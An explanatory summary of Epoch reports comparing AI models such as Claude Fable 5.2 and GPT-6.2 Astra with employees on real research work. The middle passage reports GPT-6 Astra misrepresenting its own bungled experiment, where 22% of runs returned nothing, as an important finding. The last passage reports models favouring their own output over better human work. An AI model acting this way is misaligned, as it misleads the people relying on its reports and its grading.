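Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models reached the employee standard on any task in the November round. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two models score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so a buyer who relied on benchmarks would have missed the 17-point gap.

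The zero understates what models can do, because Epoch removes tasks they have mastered. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the October round dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually make a good enough chart at the first attempt. Epoch has since given part of that work to AI. In November, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would, but not as well as an employee.

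In October, the models did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on work that required judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the tested models too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. The code had run and the percentage was presumably right, so an automatic check could easily have passed the work. A researcher would have asked why so many answers were missing. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still put too much information into a chart that a human designer kept simple.

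More examples of finished charts might help with style, but the research tasks in November revealed faults that are harder to fix this way. Models reused existing ideas, stuck to their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also favoured their own output over better human work. If Epoch used those models instead of its staff to grade the tasks, it would risk rewarding the faults that its staff had marked down.
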